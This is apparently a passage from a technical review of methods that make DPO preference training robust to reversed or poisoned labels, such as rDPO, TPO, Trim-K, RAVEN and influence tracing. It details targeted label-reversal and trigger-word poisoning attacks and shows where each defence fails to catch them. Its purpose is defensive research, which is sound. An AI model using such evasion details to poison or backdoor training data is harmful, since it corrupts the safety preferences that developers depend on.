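Choosing the assumed error rate is difficult. Afzali and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their rDPO runs, although their annotator contradicted people on 35 to 39% of pairs. A rate below the disagreement rate may be reasonable, because the annotator is sometimes right when it contradicts a person. But its errors fall mostly on close calls, so no single rate is accurate for all pairs.

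### Capping the margin

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, propose a method for cases where the preferences in the training data differ from those the model meets in use, and reversed labels are one of their tests. Part of the method allows for a share of up to ρ of the labels on any pair being wrong, and minimises the loss in the worst case. With $m$ now standing for the margin in favour of the labelled response, a wrong share of ε gives an expected loss of $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) + \varepsilon\ell(-m)$, which equals $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$. If the margin is positive, the worst case is ε = ρ. If it is negative, the worst case is ε = 0. The loss is therefore

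$$\ell_{\text{TPO}} = \ell(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0)$$

TPO adds a multiple of the margin where rDPO subtracts one, so it weakens a label's push once the model agrees with the label. Even if every label on a kind of pair points the same way, the margin stops growing at $\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.20 for ρ = 0.1. (The full method also guards against changes in the prompts and in the mixture of user groups.)

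The earlier calculation of where right and wrong labels balance also applies to both losses. The table gives the margin in favour of the better response for a group of similar pairs, calculated for a model that cannot distinguish the wrongly labelled pairs from the others.

| Wrong labels in the group | DPO | rDPO, assumed rate 0.1 | rDPO, assumed rate 0.35 | TPO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | no limit | no limit | 1.45 |
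| 35% | 0.62 | 0.79 | no limit | 0.34 |
| 65% | −0.62 | −0.79 | no limit, wrong direction | −0.34 |
| 100% | no limit, wrong direction | no limit, wrong direction | no limit, wrong direction | −2.20 |

When most labels in a category are wrong, neither rDPO nor TPO produces the correct preference. rDPO strengthens the wrong preference, especially if the developer assumes a higher error rate. TPO keeps the wrong preference weaker, but it also weakens correct preferences. At best, TPO with ρ = 0.1 produces no preference when between 44 and 56% of the labels are wrong.

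Jian and Yang tested this part of TPO on Llama-3.2-1B, with pairs of short continuations of social-media posts. The preferred continuations expressed mostly fear and some anger. They reversed 10 to 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs that a reward model scored furthest apart, and measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

Every method became less accurate as the share of reversed labels grew. With random reversals, rDPO did best, and TPO generally beat ordinary DPO. When the reversals fell on the clearest pairs, TPO did best at higher reversal rates. At lower rates, Dr.DPO did well, which gives less weight to high-loss pairs on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong.

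Jian and Yang show these accuracies only in a graph. They also never set rDPO's assumed error rate above 0.2, even when 40% of labels were wrong. A higher rate might have widened rDPO's lead when the reversals were random, but the derivation above suggests that it could have done more harm when the clearest pairs were reversed. They did not test reversing labels only within one recognisable category, which is the attack that matters most for harmlessness.

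### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues propose removing some training pairs to defend against an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. In a simple DPO model, reversing a pair's label adds a fixed vector to the gradient. The vector's length depends only on how far apart the two responses lie in the model's features, so the developer can compute it before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. The method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the longest vectors, where K is the largest number of reversals the developer wants to guard against. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

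Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can end up from one trained with DPO on clean labels. The limit holds for any choice of up to K reversed labels and includes the harm from discarding good pairs.

The test used 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of the labels reversed. Some attacks reversed labels at random, and others reversed the labels on the pairs with the longest vectors. A targeted attack reversed a set of labels chosen to push the model from its starting point in the direction opposite to the clean solution. The table shows how far each trained model was from the clean one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities over 100 candidate responses. Zero means the probabilities are identical.

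| Method | No reversals | Random | Longest vectors | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, true rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty for moving | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

When labels were reversed at random, rDPO ended up a quarter as far from the clean model as DPO did. Under the targeted attack, it ended up almost four times as far away, even though the developer had supplied the correct overall error rate. Dr.DPO did about as badly because it gives less weight to labels with high losses, and those are the correct labels once a model has fitted the attacker's.

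Trim-K's best result, 0.018, came against an attack on exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining damage comes from discarding 30% of the data, since trimming the same number of pairs from clean data also gave 0.018. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the reversed pairs, and using it alone was worse than using no defence.

Under that attack, a penalty on moving away from the starting model reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it only a little further, to 0.118. The penalty has a drawback even when nobody has attacked the data.

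The penalty can move a model further from the clean model than a small attack does. In a further test on 6,000 HH-RLHF pairs, using a slightly different measure, the targeted attack on 5% of labels left DPO 0.015 away from the clean model without the penalty and 0.039 away with it. With 30% of labels reversed, the penalty reduced the distance from 0.120 to 0.072. Adding Trim-K changed these figures by at most 0.001.

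The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low, and the true number of reversals is usually unknown. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels and picked the K that gave the result closest to the clean model on held-out pairs. Even with the clean model for comparison, which a real developer would not have, the chosen K was at least as large as the true number of reversals in only 15 of 36 cases.

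The experiments mainly used a single layer of weights on top of fixed text features and did not train a language model on the reversed labels. Trimming could also remove the wrong pairs from a human-labelled set like HH-RLHF. A refusal and a set of instructions for a crime probably lie far apart in most features, so trimming might discard many correct harmlessness labels.

### Learning which annotator to trust

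A developer can also train several weak models as annotators and let the strong model learn how much to trust each. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, called RAVEN, for weak models that label unfamiliar data. Some weak models handle such data much better than others, and the developer cannot tell which ones without correct labels.

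RAVEN gives weak model $i$ a trust weight $\theta_i$, and the weights add up to 1. For an example $x$, the strong model $f_s$ learns from the weighted average of the weak models' predictions $f_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\ \sum_i \theta_i\, f_i(x)\Big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the two predictions agree. Training alternates between adjusting the strong model to fit the weighted average and adjusting the trust weights so that the average fits the strong model. Early in training, the second step could raise the weight of whichever weak model happens to resemble the untrained strong model. RAVEN therefore begins with a warm-up that uses equal weights and only examples on which all the weak models agree. The warm-up lasts for 10 to 50% of the training steps.

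Jeon and colleagues adapted the method to DPO and tested it with Qwen2.5-0.5B annotators and Qwen2.5-7B as the strong model. The table gives the strong model's percentage win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. Each column heading lists the data that trained the annotators, then the data they labelled.

| Labels for the strong model | Helpfulness → harmlessness | Summaries → human-like replies | Harmlessness → harmlessness |
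|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 61.4 | 67.9 | 61.5 |
| Three annotators, equal weights | 62.7 | 68.1 | 61.4 |
| Three annotators, RAVEN | 64.0 | 70.4 | 63.6 |
| Original labels | 67.0 | 83.0 | 67.0 |

RAVEN scores two to three points higher than a single annotator in every column. In image classification, it usually gave the largest weight to the most accurate weak model, although it had no correct labels for comparison. Apart from the lack of poisoned data, the first column also resembles Afzali and colleagues' poisoning test, because the annotators were trained only on helpfulness labels but had to judge harmlessness.

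The annotators in these preference tests differed only in their random seeds, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge may not capture the variety of human judgment. They did not test poisoned labels. If all three annotators learned from the same poisoned human-labelled set, they would probably learn the same false preference and agree on the affected pairs, so no choice of trust weights could correct the averaged label. Those pairs would pass the warm-up filter, and the strong model would start its training on the false labels.

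Training the annotator models on labels from separate sources would offer more protection. A developer could divide the human labellers into three groups and train one annotator model on each group's labels. A dishonest worker who produced 5% of all the labels would then supply 15% of one model's training set and none of the others', so the other two models could still judge the affected pairs correctly.

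Even then, the poisoned annotator could determine the label. RAVEN gives each annotator one weight for all subjects, so an annotator that is wrong about one category but excellent elsewhere might receive more than half of the total weight. Jeon and colleagues tried separate weights for each example and found that these worked less well. Equal weights can fail too. If the poisoned annotator gives the better response a probability of 0.05 and the two clean ones give it 0.70 each, the average is 0.48, so the worse response is chosen, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the better one. Each annotator would also learn from only a third of the labels, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

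### Retraining on the strong model's most confident examples

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* proposes a remedy for cases where the pool labeled by the weak model has a different mix of examples from the human-labeled data. After training the strong model on the weak model's labels, the developer selects the examples on which the strong model is most confident and trains it on them again, still using the weak model's labels.

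The second round uses a more forgiving loss, the generalised cross-entropy. If the strong model gives the label a probability $p$, the loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. Compared with cross-entropy, the new loss multiplies each label's gradient by $p^{\,q}$. With $q$ at 0.5, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 has only a tenth of its usual gradient, while one at 0.9 keeps 95%.

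The researchers tested the method on the four image datasets described earlier, with either the weak model's training data or the pool heavily skewed. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and skew, and the mean relative gain was between 4.3% and 11.7%, depending on the dataset. Choosing confident examples mattered more than the new loss in most settings. Retraining on the whole pool instead of the confident examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while replacing the new loss with cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

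When the weak model had learned from skewed data and the pool was balanced, the high-confidence part of the pool contained fewer minority examples. Its mixture was therefore closer to that of the weak model's training data, which is better according to the theory. If the minority examples in a preference dataset are dangerous requests, retraining on the high-confidence part might leave out many of the pairs that teach harmlessness.

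The method assumes that confident examples are mostly labelled correctly. The researchers did not test poisoned labels, and a successful attack would probably break this assumption. Suppose the annotator prefers the harmful response throughout a category that makes up 5% of the pool, and the strong model has learned to agree confidently with those labels. If the developer keeps the most confident 30% of the pool and this includes the whole category, the category's share rises from 5% to 17%. Any correct labels left in the category would contradict the strong model, so the forgiving loss would give them almost no weight. Confidence weighting has the same weakness.

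### Checking the annotator against trusted human labels

The developer can't use the pool without human labels to tell whether the annotator or a strong model that contradicts it is right, so they eventually have to pay for some trusted labels. The simplest check is to have trusted people label a random sample of the pool and count how often the annotator disagrees with them.

Suppose a healthy annotator disagrees with people on a share $p_0$ of pairs, and the developer wants to notice a rise to $p_1$. For a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real rise 80% of the time, the number of labels is about

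$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Noticing a rise from 35 to 40% takes about 725 labels. This is cheap compared with the 21,000 in the original human-labelled set.

The check needs far fewer labels when the developer knows which category to examine. If the whole rise lies in a category that makes up 15% of the pool, disagreement within that category has risen by $5/0.15$, or 33 points, to 68%. About 16 labels from the category are then enough. A healthy annotator would contradict five or six of them and the poisoned annotator about eleven, so ten or more would be cause for alarm.

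The table shows how much this knowledge matters when an attack targets a smaller category. It assumes that disagreement rises from 35% to 68% within the poisoned category and stays the same elsewhere. The last row uses a stricter test for each category, so that checking 100 categories still gives a false alarm only about 5% of the time.

| Poisoned category | How the developer samples | Trusted labels needed |
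|---|---|---|
| 15% of the pool | At random from the whole pool | 725 |
| 15% of the pool | From the category | 16 |
| 1% of the pool | At random from the whole pool | 161,000 |
| 1% of the pool | From the category | 16 |
| 1% of the pool | 38 from each of 100 equal categories | 3,800 |

A random check for the 1% category would need more than three times as many labels as there are pairs in Afzali and colleagues' HH-RLHF pool. Checking each category separately is practical only if one of the developer's categories matches the attacker's. If the poisoned 1% is part of a topic that makes up 15% of the pool, disagreement on the whole topic rises by only about two percentage points, and the developer would need about 3,600 labels from that topic instead of 16.

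An attacker could tie the false preference to prompts that contain a certain word, or to responses that mention a certain company, and a developer who sorts prompts by subject would not isolate either. To narrow the search, the developer could train a second annotator on labels from different people and buy trusted labels where the two annotators confidently disagree. The developer could also start with the requests where a wrong preference would be most dangerous, even without signs of an attack.

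The calculation assumes the healthy disagreement rate is known. If the developer must estimate it from a second sample, each sample needs about 1,470 labels to detect a rise from 35% to 40%. The healthy rate can also differ between categories, so a category with many near-ties may look poisoned when it is only difficult. Trusted people also disagree with each other, so it helps to have several of them judge each pair.

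This kind of check would have helped in the poisoning experiment's scenario. An annotator trained only on helpfulness labels probably disagrees with people on about half of harmlessness pairs. A developer who expected 35% disagreement would need about 80 human harmlessness labels to notice the difference, and could do so before any poisoning took place.

Developers can also use trusted labels to repair the fault. At the highest poisoning ratio, there were perhaps 2,600 reversed harmlessness labels and no correct ones. If the safe reply wins 90% of honest comparisons, the developer would need to add more than 3,250 honest labels for the safe reply to win most comparisons in the category. A bare majority would leave the annotator almost undecided, so more labels would be better. Finding and removing the reversed labels would require fewer new labels.

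### Tracing an error back to the labels that caused it

Once the developer has found pairs that the annotator gets wrong, the next step is to find the human labels responsible. Influence-based methods estimate how each training label changed the model's loss on a trusted pair. One training step of size $\eta$ on label $i$ changes the loss on trusted pair $v$ by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_v \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_v \cdot \nabla\ell_i$$

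Training on label $i$ also improves the model on the trusted pair if the two gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse there if they point in opposite directions. The developer adds up these effects over all the trusted pairs in the suspicious category, ranks the training labels by the harm they did, and has people read the worst ones.

For example, a trusted person might prefer a refusal over instructions for getting into someone's bank account, while the annotator prefers the instructions. A training label that favours instructions for opening a stranger's safe would have a gradient opposing that of the trusted pair, so it would rank as harmful. A label about cake recipes would have a gradient almost unrelated to the trusted pair's, so it would score near zero.

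The pipeline makes this search easier than it would be in a large model. The original error is in a set of about 21,000 human labels, and the model that learned from them is small, so computing a gradient for every label is practical. Nobody needs to trace the strong model's behaviour through the 49,500 pool labels one by one, because the small model produced them all.

A label's gradient shrinks as the annotator comes to agree with it, so poisoned labels that the annotator has learned thoroughly could seem to have little influence if the developer computes gradients only at the end of training. The developer can avoid this by adding up the labels' effects at several points in training, including early ones.

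The direction of a label's influence is more informative than its size. Trim-K ranks pairs by how large an effect reversing their labels could have. Under the targeted attack, its top 30% of pairs contained 42% of the reversed ones, compared with an expected 30% for a random selection. Trim-K doesn't use trusted labels, which are needed to judge whether an effect is harmful.

The theory behind *PORT* also combines the size of an effect with a second quantity. Zhu and colleagues write the distortion that noisy labels cause in the gradient as

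$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\eta(z)\,\big(\nabla\ell(-z) - \nabla\ell(z)\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta(z)$ is the probability that the label on pair $z$ is reversed, and $-z$ is the same pair with the opposite label. A pair distorts training most when its label is likely to be wrong and reversing it changes the gradient a lot. The developer does not know $\eta(z)$, so *PORT* uses a substitute computed from the model's own probabilities. It compares the two responses token by token and gives less weight in training to the tokens at places where the model assigns an unusually high probability to the rejected response's token and an unusually low probability to the preferred response's token.

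Zhu and colleagues designed this method for random errors and close comparisons, and report that it beats methods that weight whole responses. But like Dr.DPO, it depends on the model's predictions conflicting with the wrong labels, so it would probably work less well against poisoned labels that the model has already learned.

Similarly, influence-based tracing can find the labels behind an error only if the trusted pairs include examples of that error. If the false preference appears only when the prompt contains an unusual word, and no trusted pair contains that word, the reversed labels may look harmless. Removing a few of the worst labels may not fix the error, because many similar reversals can each have a small effect. After removing the labels, the developer has to retrain the annotator, check it on fresh trusted pairs from the same category, relabel the pool, and retrain the strong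 model from its state before it was trained on the old labels.
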